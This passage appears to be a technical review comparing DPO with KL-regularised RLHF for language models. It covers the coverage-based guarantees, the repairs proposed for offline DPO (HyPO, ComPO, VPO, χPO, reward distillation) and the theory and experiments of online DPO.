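Z is the reference's average of exp(r̂/β). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so log Z ≥ E_ref[r̂]/β. Therefore

KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_ref[r̂])/β ≤ 2R'/β

This is their Lemma 4.1. With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

A simpler argument also gives this limit. The reference has no penalty, and no policy can beat the reference's average score by more than 2R'. A policy with a penalty above 2R' would therefore do worse than the reference on the penalised objective. So the limit holds for any policy that does at least as well as the reference on that objective, even if optimisation is imperfect.

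Theorem 4.2 then gives RLHF a shortfall of order C_KL·√ε, where C_KL is the constant for a ball of size 2R'/β. If the true rewards lie in the same range as the model's scores, the target policy is also in the ball. Since C_KL never exceeds C_glo, RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's.

### Is the bounded-reward assumption fair to DPO?

Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model's scores had no limit. The policy would then put all of its probability on a response outside the data if that response had an unlimited score. They consider a limit realistic for reward models, whose scores developers routinely clip. However, they see no natural class of policies that would limit DPO's implicit rewards everywhere.

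Huang and colleagues describe such a class, made up of the target policies for a set of bounded reward functions. If DPO can choose only among these policies, it amounts to fitting a reward model and returning its exact optimum. RLHF does the same in Song and colleagues' analysis, so DPO has the same guarantee. Song and colleagues give a similar result in an appendix, where DPO matches RLHF's guarantee if every policy with a reverse KL above 2R'/β is discarded first.

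Ordinary DPO training has no such restriction, and adding one would be hard. In PPO, the reward model scores every response the policy samples, so clipping its output limits the reward of any response. Clipping the log-ratios in the DPO loss, however, affects only the responses in the dataset. Discarding policies with a large reverse KL would mean measuring that KL, which in practice requires sampling from each policy.

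The assumption is therefore fair to DPO as developers normally use it. But the theorems compare bounded rewards with unbounded ones, and their proofs don't depend on RLHF sampling from the policy. Sampling matters because it is the practical way to find the optimum and control the reverse KL.

### How strong is the guarantee for RLHF?

Limiting the reverse KL does little to limit the density ratio. Suppose the reference gives some response with probability 10^-24, which makes C_glo at least 10^24. A policy whose reverse KL is at most 20 nats can still give that response 37% of the time. C_KL is then at least 3.7 × 10^23, so RLHF's guarantee is hardly better than DPO's.

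The proof only has to cover π* and π̂, so the formula for the optimum gives a better bound. For both policies, the reward divided by β is at most R'/β and log Z is at least −R'/β, so the density ratio is at most exp(2R'/β), however rare the response. This is an advantage over DPO, whose density ratio has no such limit.

For R' = 1 and β = 0.1, however, the limit is e^20, or about 5 × 10^8. If the true and estimated rewards both lie between −1 and 1, the shortfall can't exceed 4. Even with the tighter √(C·ε) bound, ε would have to be below about 10^-8 to guarantee a shortfall smaller than that. Song and colleagues' summarisation dataset has about 93,000 training pairs, and the squared error of a fitted reward typically falls no faster than one over the number of pairs, which here is about 10^-5. The theorem alone therefore can't explain good results at this β, although actual shortfalls may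 be far smaller than the worst case.

Song and colleagues also say they don't know whether RLHF needs KL-ball coverage. They conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough, because a policy with a bounded KL can still have an exponentially large density ratio.

An example by Huang and colleagues shows the danger. Suppose that the data consist of 1,000 pairs and that the reference gives four responses:

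| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 |
| Rare 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Rare 2 | 0.05% | 0 |

The learner is given all of this except which rare response is good. There is a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, and the learner may then treat the wrong one as good. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy for that mistaken reward gives Rare 2 in 96% of cases, and its average true reward is 0.02. A policy that always gave the safe response would average 0.5, and its density ratio is only 2.

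At β = 0.1, the policy outputs Rare 2 only 13% of the time, but a stronger penalty also limits what the policy can gain when the reward estimate is right. Huang and colleagues show with a more elaborate example that no choice of β avoids the problem in general. They present this as a failure of DPO, but the example applies equally to RLHF with a KL penalty, because their version of DPO fits a reward and returns the exact optimum for that reward.

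### A sharper analysis

Under the KL penalty, small reward errors cause very small shortfalls, a fact Song and colleagues' proof doesn't use. The shortfall equals β · KL(π̂‖π*), and a KL divergence between similar distributions grows with the square of their difference. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives each of two equally good responses half the time. Overrating one by 0.1 causes a shortfall of 0.00125, while overrating it by 0.01 causes only 0.0000125.

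This is the starting point of Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which one sees a situation, chooses a single action and receives a reward, so it fits the view of a response as one action. They prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_f[(r̂ − r)²]

Here the average runs over the optimal policy for some blend of the true and estimated rewards. The squared error falls roughly as one over the number of labels, so halving the shortfall takes about twice as many labels, compared with four times as many under the older analysis. Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

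Under KL-ball coverage, the number of labels needed for a shortfall of δ is of order C_KL/(β·δ), while Song and colleagues' theorem implies C_KL²/δ². For C_KL = 1,000, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first gives a million labels and the second ten billion, leaving out constants and the complexity of the reward model. If the labels are preferences, a large reward range increases the number needed, because labellers almost always choose the better of two responses with very different rewards and so reveal little about the size of the gap. In Zhao, Ye and colleagues' analysis, the number of labels grows by a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward.

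They also propose a two-stage procedure. The reference first generates responses, people label them, and developers fit a reward and compute its optimal policy. That policy then generates a second batch, people label it too, and developers refit the reward to all the data. The number of labels needed is of order

D²/β² + 1/(β·δ)

Another measure of coverage, D², is the largest possible squared error on any one response divided by the average squared error over the reference's responses. Because D² depends on what the reward model can learn from other responses, it can be small even when the density ratio is infinite. In Song and colleagues' example of three responses with shared features, D² is only 10 if the data contain equal numbers of scores for the first two and none for the third.

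Poor coverage adds a fixed number of labels in this formula, whereas in the KL-ball result it multiplies the number needed for every improvement in accuracy. However, the second batch needs new labels, so the result supports collecting fresh judgements on the policy's responses but provides little evidence about sampling from the policy with an old reward model. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) points out that the bound can also grow with the number of prompts. That paper's own bound for online RLHF avoids this growth for small shortfalls, but requires a number of labels proportional to 1/δ².

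### Can offline data be enough?

Later work shows that learning from fixed data doesn't always require KL-ball coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) reached the faster 1/δ rate with single-policy coverage in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. Their method is pessimistic, meaning it lowers the estimated reward of responses with little data.

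They also prove that, in the worst case, every offline method needs a number of labels proportional to C*/(β·δ). This lower bound applies to RLHF with a fixed reward model as much as to DPO, so it doesn't show that PPO should beat DPO on the same labels. Comparing the bound with the two-stage procedure does suggest that new labels help when the desired shortfall is small.

Pessimism may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves the 1/δ rate for fitting a reward to offline preferences and using the exact optimal policy for that reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible target policy has density ratios to the reference between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). The data therefore only need to cover the reference's responses, which they do if they were sampled from the reference.

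The required number of comparisons includes a factor of exp(2/β). At β = 0.1, the formula gives about 8 × 10^10 comparisons, multiplied by further terms for the desired shortfall and the complexity of the reward model. The paper's simulations used β = 1 and six possible actions, and tested only online learning, so they provide no evidence about weak penalties on offline data.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) establishes almost exactly how fast offline learning can be when each prompt-response pair has a separate reward. With S prompts, A responses and n labels, the best achievable worst-case shortfall is of order S·A·C*/(β·n) under a strong penalty and √(S·A·C*/n) under a weak one. The two formulas meet when β is about √(S·A·C*/n), so at β = 0.1 the faster rate starts at roughly 100 · S·A·C* labels, ignoring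 logarithmic factors. A language model has far too many possible responses for this to be practical, so training has to rely on similarities between responses.

The direction of the penalty also affects how much the data must cover. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a 1/δ rate for a forward-KL penalty with single-policy coverage. But under this penalty the best policy may use responses that the reference never gives, and offline data may then be unable to identify it. The forward optimum can also need more coverage than the reverse optimum at the same β. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and β = 1, the largest density ratio was 59 under the forward penalty and 10 under the reverse.

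*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* argues that even global coverage doesn't guarantee that DPO finds the best policy. If the network can't represent the target policy, the result depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Changing those frequencies can make DPO move the policy in the right direction, in the wrong direction or not at all, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

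This shows that broad data alone may not make the implicit reward accurate on average. It is consistent with Theorem 4.1, which assumes that accuracy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also proves a lower bound on DPO's shortfall that depends on the number of features and comparisons, although the proof requires a specially constructed vocabulary.

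## Can offline training be repaired without going fully online

DPO sets the odds between the two responses in each labelled pair but does not constrain their combined probability. Developers can add a penalty that does, without collecting new labels or training against a reward model. The penalty can be a reverse KL measured on the policy's own responses, a likelihood term measured on stored responses, or a change to the loss that penalizes large density ratios much more heavily.

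### Adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO

DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if one could discard every policy whose reverse KL from the reference exceeds 2R'/β, where R' limits the size of the reward model's scores. HyPO, the method by Song and colleagues, approximates this by turning the limit into a penalty:

L_DPO(π) + λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

In theory λ follows from the limit, but R' is unknown in practice, so developers have to tune λ. One training step works as follows:

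1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs from the dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Draw prompts from the same dataset and let the current policy write responses to them.
3. Compute log(π/π_ref) for each new response, treat it as a constant, and multiply it by the response's log-probability. Differentiating the average gives the reverse-KL gradient.
4. Add λ times this term to the DPO loss and update the policy, which then writes the responses for the next step.

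In the experiments, the researchers sampled two responses per prompt from the policy and, to reduce noise, weighted each response by its log-ratio minus the other's. If the log-ratios are 60 and 40, the weights are 20 and −20, so the update makes the first response less likely and the second more likely.

Nobody labels or scores these responses, but they can still reveal a problem that the pairs miss. In an earlier example, the reference gives a response once in a billion attempts and the policy gives it 9.5% of the time. Its log-ratio is 18.4, compared with −0.1 for the usual responses, so the penalty sharply lowers its probability as soon as the policy writes it, whether the response is excellent or nonsense.

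Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation dataset. They trained two Pythia models for one pass over the preference pairs, with three random seeds per method. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries per model.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
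| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

The reverse KL fell by far more than it varied between seeds. The gain in win rate is fairly clear for the larger model but less certain for the smaller one, whose win rates varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. HyPO's policies were still far from the reference. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 49 nats is at least 0.9 nats per token.

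The coverage theorem may not explain these gains. Song and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which makes the limit 2R'/β 40 nats if reward scores lie between −1 and 1, and 100 nats if they lie between −2.5 and 2.5. The larger model's summaries scored about 2.5 on average, so the DPO policy's 69 nats may already have been within the limit. Both methods used the same β, so the results don't show whether DPO with a larger β would have done as well.

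When the researchers trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO again drifted less from the reference than DPO did.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only the last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares responses with those of another model, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. However, HyPO also penalized response length in this experiment and DPO did not, so we can't attribute HyPO's better results to the KL term alone.

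HyPO's win rate on TL;DR was still lower than PPO's. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may therefore not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. HyPO already controls the reverse KL with on-policy samples, so the remaining gap is evidence that this control is only part of PPO's advantage.

### Slowing down instead of pulling back

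*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* uses unlabelled samples differently. Its method, comparison-based preference optimisation (ComPO), is meant for pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference. ComPO makes many small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer, 1,800 per update in most of the online experiments. For each change, a comparison oracle tests whether the preferred responses become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If more than a fifth of the changes pass, ComPO moves the weights towards those changes and away from the ones that fail. Otherwise, it skips the update. DPO can lower its loss while both likelihoods fall, but a change with that effect fails ComPO's test.

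In ComPO's online version, the current policy also generates unlabelled responses. ComPO averages their log-ratios per token and takes smaller steps once this average passes a threshold. HyPO's penalty moves the policy back towards the reference, whereas ComPO's only makes the policy's steps smaller in the direction the pairs indicate.

The paper proves a guarantee for an idealised version of ComPO that computes each proposed policy's reverse KL exactly and rejects any update that would push it above a limit. If the data cover all policies within the limit, the trained policy falls short of the best of them by at most the coverage constant times the square root of the implicit reward's squared error. The theorem doesn't show that ComPO makes this error small, and it doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which enforces no limit.

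The smaller steps raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate over offline ComPO by 0.35, 1.23 and 2.07 points on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the paper's repeated runs with a different model, scores typically varied by about 0.9 points, so each of these gains could be noise. But the smaller steps scored higher in all nine comparisons across the three models, and Gemma-3-4B gained 5.6 points on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

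### A likelihood term on stored responses

Developers who want to avoid generating text during training can add a term that keeps stored responses likely:

L_DPO(π) − η · E_ref[log π(y|x)]

Here η sets the strength of the term. If the stored responses come from the reference model, adding the term is the same as adding η · KL(π_ref‖π), apart from a constant. A common variant uses the dataset's preferred responses instead, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning alongside DPO.

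Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive such a term from pessimism. Many reward functions fit a finite set of labels about equally well. Their method, VPO, favours reward functions under which even the best policy would score low. Adding a constant to every reward would change that score without affecting the fit, so VPO sets the average reward of a chosen group of responses to zero. Suppose the group consists of reference responses. Averaging the DPO formula r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z over them gives

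0 = −β · KL(π_ref‖π) + β log Z

The last term is the best policy's score on the penalised objective, and the reference's score is zero. The forward KL, multiplied by β, is therefore the improvement over the reference that the implicit reward predicts, and penalising it favours smaller predicted improvements. For online training, VPO reverses the sign of this term to encourage exploration.

The term helps in the earlier example where labellers compare only A and B. The DPO loss is the same whether C has a probability of 6% or 90%, but the forward KL is 0.12 nats at 6% and 1.87 nats at 90%. Of all the policies with the lowest DPO loss, the one that leaves C at its reference probability of 10% has the smallest forward KL.

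If training keeps the forward KL below δ nats, the policy must give the reference's responses a total probability of at least e^(−δ), leaving at most 1 − e^(−δ) for responses that the reference never gives. For δ = 0.1 that is 9.5%, so the limit would still allow the policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample, whose reverse KL is infinite. Limiting the forward KL therefore limits the total probability of such responses, but not the density ratio of any single one or the reverse KL.

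A stricter limit would also hold back improvement. Keeping new responses below 1% requires limiting forward KL to about 0.01 nats, which allows the average reward to rise by at most about 7% of the range of possible rewards.

A likelihood term on preferred responses controls less. It directly addresses likelihood displacement by discouraging the average log-likelihood of these responses from falling, but the log-likelihood of individual responses can still fall much further than the average. A large model can also memorise the stored responses while its behaviour on other prompts changes. The term also pulls the policy towards the distribution of preferred responses in the data, which may differ from the optimal policy. In the earlier example with mediocre, good and excellent responses, 47% of preferred responses are mediocre, but the target policy gives mediocre responses only 28% of the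 time.

The theoretical guarantees for these methods depend on strong assumptions. Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's shortfall shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of pairs when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their bound depends on how well the data cover the target policy's features, but its constants also depend on the features of the policy that training returns. They note that Liu and colleagues (2024) concurrently analysed a similar method for more general reward functions.

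Huang and colleagues object that such general results require a convex set of policies, meaning that a network able to represent two policies can also represent one that chooses between them at random, with any odds. Language models don't generally have this property, and Huang and colleagues prove that without it, the likelihood term does not give a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

Their example with two rare responses shows why. The learner knows that one of them is good but has no data on either. The two candidate policies give the same probabilities to the common responses but swap the probabilities of the two rare ones. Both rare responses are equally likely under the reference, so the forward KL is the same for both policies and can't help the learner choose between them.

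The experimental evidence is limited too. Cen and colleagues trained three models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer with the wrong ones. DPO's accuracy fell after about 1,000 updates, while VPO's held steady. Each question has one right answer, so these results are weak evidence about open-ended writing. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with similar responses can reduce likelihood displacement more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term.

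Fisch and colleagues bring back a reward model but keep training offline. The reward model scores every stored response once before training. The policy then learns to match the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses to the difference between their scores. This target is finite, so the implicit rewards don't grow without limit as they can under DPO. The responses need no preference labels, so the dataset can be much broader. With sufficiently diverse data, the method has the same optimum as RLHF.

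Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic version optimizes for the worst case among several plausible reward models, which they show is equivalent to adding a KL term. Song and colleagues describe this term as a forward KL that needs only reference samples. Fisch and colleagues report results similar to those of DPO and IPO when the preference data are unbiased, and significantly better results when the data are biased.

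### Penalising the density ratio itself

A reverse-KL penalty averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's responses. Huang and colleagues use a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which averages the ratio itself:

C_π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The standard χ² divergence is C_π − 1. In the earlier example of a policy that moves half its probability onto a one-in-10^20 response, the reverse KL is only about 22 nats, but C_π is about 2.5 × 10^19.

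This difference determines how much a policy can gain from errors in the estimated reward. Let ε be the mean squared error on reference responses. On the policy's own responses, the average error can be as large as √(C_π·ε), so the policy can look better than it is by that amount. But the χ² penalty subtracts β·C_π, and

√(C_π·ε) − β·C_π ≤ ε/(4β)

for any value of C_π. Exploiting errors therefore never brings more than a small net gain. The KL penalty gives no such protection. In the example above, the error could be as large as 5 × 10^9 · √ε, but the penalty would be only 22β.

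χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) applies this idea offline by changing one function in the DPO loss. Let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the density ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. Where DPO uses log ρ, χPO uses ρ + log ρ:

L_χPO(π) = −E_D[log σ(clip(β(ρ⁺ + log ρ⁺) − β(ρ⁻ + log ρ⁻)))]

If the true rewards lie between 0 and R, the clip function limits the difference to the range from −2R to 2R. The logarithm remains because a pure χ² penalty can make the optimal probability of a response exactly zero, in which case the substitution behind DPO fails. The loss therefore corresponds to a χ² penalty plus a reverse-KL penalty.

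Under this combined penalty, the optimal policy's density ratio never exceeds 1 + R/β, whereas under the KL penalty alone it can be as high as about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

The table shows both penalties at β = 0.05 for the example with two rare responses, when the learner picks the wrong response.

| Response | Reference | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | χPO |
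|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99.4% |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare 1 | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare 2 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Average true reward | | | | 0.02 | 0.50 |

DPO makes the safe response much less likely, although it is the better of the two common responses, while χPO makes it more likely. χPO's caution would be a disadvantage if Rare 2 really were the good response, because χPO's policy would still average only 0.50, while DPO's would average 0.98.

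Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with every policy at once, to the extent that the data cover that policy. If π_c is any comparison policy and C_c is its average density ratio, χPO's average reward falls short of π_c's by at most the order of

√(C_c·ε) + β·C_c + ε/β

The first term comes from errors on the comparison policy's responses, the second from the penalty making the trained policy more conservative, and the third from errors the trained policy still exploits. Setting β to √(ε/C_c) makes all three equal to √(C_c·ε). This is a single-policy coverage guarantee, because the data only have to cover the comparison policy, not the policy that training returns. The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences, which may be circular.

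Some results for KL-penalised learning also need little coverage, but they concern a fixed β. Huang and colleagues judge policies by reward alone, so β has to shrink as the data grow, or the penalty would keep the policy from the best responses. With 10,000 labels and β = 0.01, the density ratio exp(R/β) can reach e^100 for R = 1. Reward errors shrink far too slowly to offset the growth of this ratio.

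The χPO guarantee assumes that implicit rewards are bounded for every response. The earlier example policy, which gives a one-in-a-billion response 9.5% of the time, has a density ratio of 95 million for that response. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is a plausible 1.8 under DPO but 9.5 million under χPO, which no bounded reward function could produce. The assumption therefore rules out this policy. But the response would probably never appear in a real dataset, and clipping affects only pairs in the dataset, so nothing in the loss directly prevents the trained policy from producing it. As with DPO, whether it does depends largely on how the network generalises.

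χPO's β is also not comparable with DPO's. At β = 0.05 and R = 1, the optimal density ratio is at most 21, which limits the reverse KL to 3 nats for a whole response. The DPO policies in the summarisation experiments moved 45 and 69 nats. Allowing χPO anything like that distance would require an extremely small β.

### What each repair costs

All of these methods need the policy and the reference model. The table shows what they need in addition.

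| Method | Generation during training | Extra models | Main settings besides β |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | Yes, unlabelled | None | λ |
| Online ComPO | Yes, unlabelled | None | Size and number of random changes, step size, several thresholds |
| DPO with a likelihood term | No | None | η |
| Reward distillation | No | One or more reward models, before training only | Strength of the pessimism, if used |
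| χPO | No | None | Clipping limit |

The likelihood term adds little computation if it uses preferred responses, since DPO computes their probabilities anyway. A forward KL to the reference may require generating reference responses, but only once. χPO processes the same text as DPO, but its β is hard to choose because the best value depends on how well the data cover a policy that is not yet known. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose this value from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, avoids the problem, but the upper bound on the shortfall then grows with C_c instead of √C_c, which makes it ten times larger when C_c = 100.

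None of the methods that avoid generating responses measures the reverse KL during training. Developers can still measure it afterwards by sampling from the finished policy, and retrain with other settings if it is too high. This takes far fewer samples than generating responses at every update.

ComPO saves memory because it doesn't need gradients for the whole model, but it is slow because it tests many random changes to the model. Testing 600 changes to a 7-billion-parameter model took about 50 seconds on 30 A40 GPUs. The offline experiments used 100 updates with 1,600 changes each, which would take nearly four hours at that speed. The online version must also generate responses, which adds more time.

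HyPO takes longer to train than DPO, mostly because it has to generate responses. On TL;DR, with four GPUs, training took 1 to 2 hours with DPO and 4 to 5 hours with HyPO. On UltraFeedback, with eight A100 GPUs, it took 3 hours with DPO and 18 with HyPO. Unlike PPO, HyPO needs no reward model or value network, which makes it simpler and saves memory. Skipping the reward model would save relatively little time, though, because scoring a response is much faster than generating it, as Fisch and colleagues point out.

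## What is gained by labelling the model's own new responses?

HyPO, which leaves the policy's responses unlabelled, makes an unusual response less likely whether it is excellent or nonsense. A label can distinguish the two. In the earlier example where labellers compared only responses A and B, one of the policies with the lowest DPO loss gave a third response, C, 90% of the time. If that policy writes 100 new pairs, about 18 will contain C and either A or B. Labels on those pairs show whether C is preferred, so the next update can raise or lower its probability.

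### Online DPO step by step

Online DPO repeats ordinary DPO on pairs that the current policy has just written. One round works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current policy write two responses to each.
2. Ask a labeller which response is better. The labeller can be a person, another language model or a reward model.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on the labelled pairs, usually with the original reference policy in the log-ratios.
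4. Use the updated policy to write the responses for the next round.

The loss treats the responses as fixed text and contains no estimate of the reverse KL, so any advantage over offline DPO must come from which pairs are labelled. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early version of this approach, Online AI Feedback, in which a language model picks the better response and the IPO or SLiC loss can replace DPO's.

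Versions also differ in how they use older pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that trains only on the newest batch. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes one that adds each new pair to all the earlier ones. Researchers usually call the method iterative DPO when each round has a large batch and many updates.

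### Why later batches are more informative

In online training, coverage changes from round to round, whereas the static theory treats it as a fixed property of a dataset. Kim and colleagues base their explanation on this change. If an update moves the policy closer to the target policy, the policy's responses cover the target's responses better. The next batch then gives a more accurate estimate of the target, which brings the policy closer still. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

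Their proof uses linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

Here φ describes a response by d numerical features, and θ gives each feature a weight. The reference has weights of zero and the target has weights θ*. The error of a policy is the distance between its weights and θ*, and the weights must lie within distance R of zero.

Coverage depends on how much the features vary. For example, if almost all responses in a batch have the same length, their labels provide little information about the right weight for length. Let C(r) be the largest ratio, over all combinations of features, of the variance under the target to the variance under a policy at distance r from it. C(r) can grow exponentially with r, and it falls to 1 when the policy reaches the target.

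Suppose that β is about 1/R, which amounts to assuming bounded rewards. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, a round with n labels then takes the policy from distance r to a distance of about

R · √(C(r)/n)

The table follows this formula for R = 7, C(r) = e^r and 4,900 labels per round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,097 | 3.3 |
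| 2 | 3.3 | 27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The first round leaves a large error, but it improves coverage by a factor of 40, which helps the second round. If the reference model had generated all four batches, the coverage constant would have stayed at 1,097 and the final distance would have been 1.7.

Kim and colleagues turn this into a comparison of how many labels each approach needs to reach a distance of ε. With C as the coverage constant at distance R, the orders of magnitude are:

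- Offline: at least C/ε²
- On-policy: at most the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

For C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 labels offline and 4,900 on-policy, with constants dropped. Offline, poor coverage multiplies the number of labels needed for every gain in precision, whereas on-policy it multiplies only a logarithmic term.

The 4,900 figure also omits a logarithmic factor. The theorem uses equal-sized batches, and reaching ε takes about ln(R/ε) ≈ 4.2 rounds, so the total is closer to 21,000. Kim and colleagues show that shrinking batches followed by one large final batch can remove most of this increase if coverage worsens quickly enough with distance. They conclude that labels are most useful early in training, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

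The theorem bounds the KL between the trained policy and the target in both directions, so the advantage it describes doesn't depend on whether training is mode-seeking or mode-covering.

### What the proof assumes

The offline lower bound is a worst case, which Kim and colleagues prove using a single prompt and a reference model chosen to make learning hard. It applies to every method that uses only labels on the reference model's responses, including RLHF with a reward model trained once. If a different model wrote the pairs, the bound depends on that model's coverage instead.

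The on-policy upper bound needs stronger assumptions. The target must be one of the linear softmax policies, and every feature must vary under it. Each round must find the exact minimum of the DPO loss. The labels must follow the true Bradley–Terry preferences; otherwise the policy converges to the labeller's preferences, including any mistakes. The size of the first batch must be at least proportional to C. Below that threshold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the first update improves coverage.

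The figures above leave out large constants. The required batch size includes a factor of 52e⁴, about 2,800, and further factors that grow with the number of features. The figures therefore compare rates and do not predict how many labels a real model needs. The proof guarantees an advantage only when ε is small enough for the difference in rates to outweigh these constants.

Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that avoids the dependence on coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen so that the labels are informative about every feature. Two rounds are then enough, each with on the order of d · R²/ε² labels. But finding this distribution requires optimising over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for a language model.

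### Experiments with new labels

Kim and colleagues first tested online DPO on Reddit summaries using a small Pythia model, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. Online DPO ran for five rounds, while the offline baseline made five passes over the pairs from the first round. On average over five runs, online DPO kept improving, but offline DPO levelled off early and then got slightly worse.

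They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as the labeller. Before training, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0%. Three rounds of online DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning were about the same for both methods.

The results agree with the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. In the summarisation experiment, each round labelled new responses to the same prompts, so five rounds used about five times as many labels as the baseline. Labelling more of the reference model's responses might have produced part of the gain.

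Xiong and colleagues compared offline DPO with a hybrid method, using the same number of labels for each. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful dialogues, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. Offline DPO used 77,000 pairs written by an earlier model. The hybrid method started with 25,000 of these pairs and collected another 52,000 over three rounds. In each new pair, one response came from the latest policy and the other from the starting model.

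The hybrid method reached an average true reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which neither had trained on, the rewards were 2.46 and 1.71. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts, the hybrid method won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. The hybrid model's responses were only slightly longer, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

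This is better evidence that the choice of responses to label matters. But another of their methods, which sampled new responses and scored them with a reward model trained on the old pairs, reached 2.59. Most of the gain therefore didn't require new true preferences, and the coverage argument doesn't explain why.

### Which policy should serve as the reference?

Each round of online training can keep the original reference or replace it with the latest policy. Kim and colleagues argue for keeping the original. If a round starts from policy π_k, uses it as the reference and finds the exact optimum, the result is proportional to π_k · exp(r/β). After K rounds, the policy is proportional to

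π_ref · exp(K · r/β)

This is the target policy for a penalty of β/K, so every round weakens the penalty. In the first toy example, the target for β = 1 gives the best response, C, a probability of 34%. This would stay at 34% with the original reference, but replacing the reference in every round would raise it to 66% after two rounds and 98% after five.

Their experiment used REBEL, a method that fits differences between log-ratios to differences between reward-model scores and uses the latest policy as its reference. REBEL's AlpacaEval win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% in the fifth. A corrected version, which subtracts the reward that the policy has already learned, was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. However, REBEL's drop of 0.9 points is no larger than the usual variation between runs on this benchmark, so the evidence for degradation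 is weak.

Other researchers have had good results with a moving reference. *Humanline* (2025) reloads both the policy and the reference from the latest checkpoint at the start of each round. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model on mathematics problems with online DPO. They found that a fixed reference could make responses collapse to very short ones, and the reward on held-out problems fell as well. They suspect the cause was the starting model's tendency to write either very short or very long answers.

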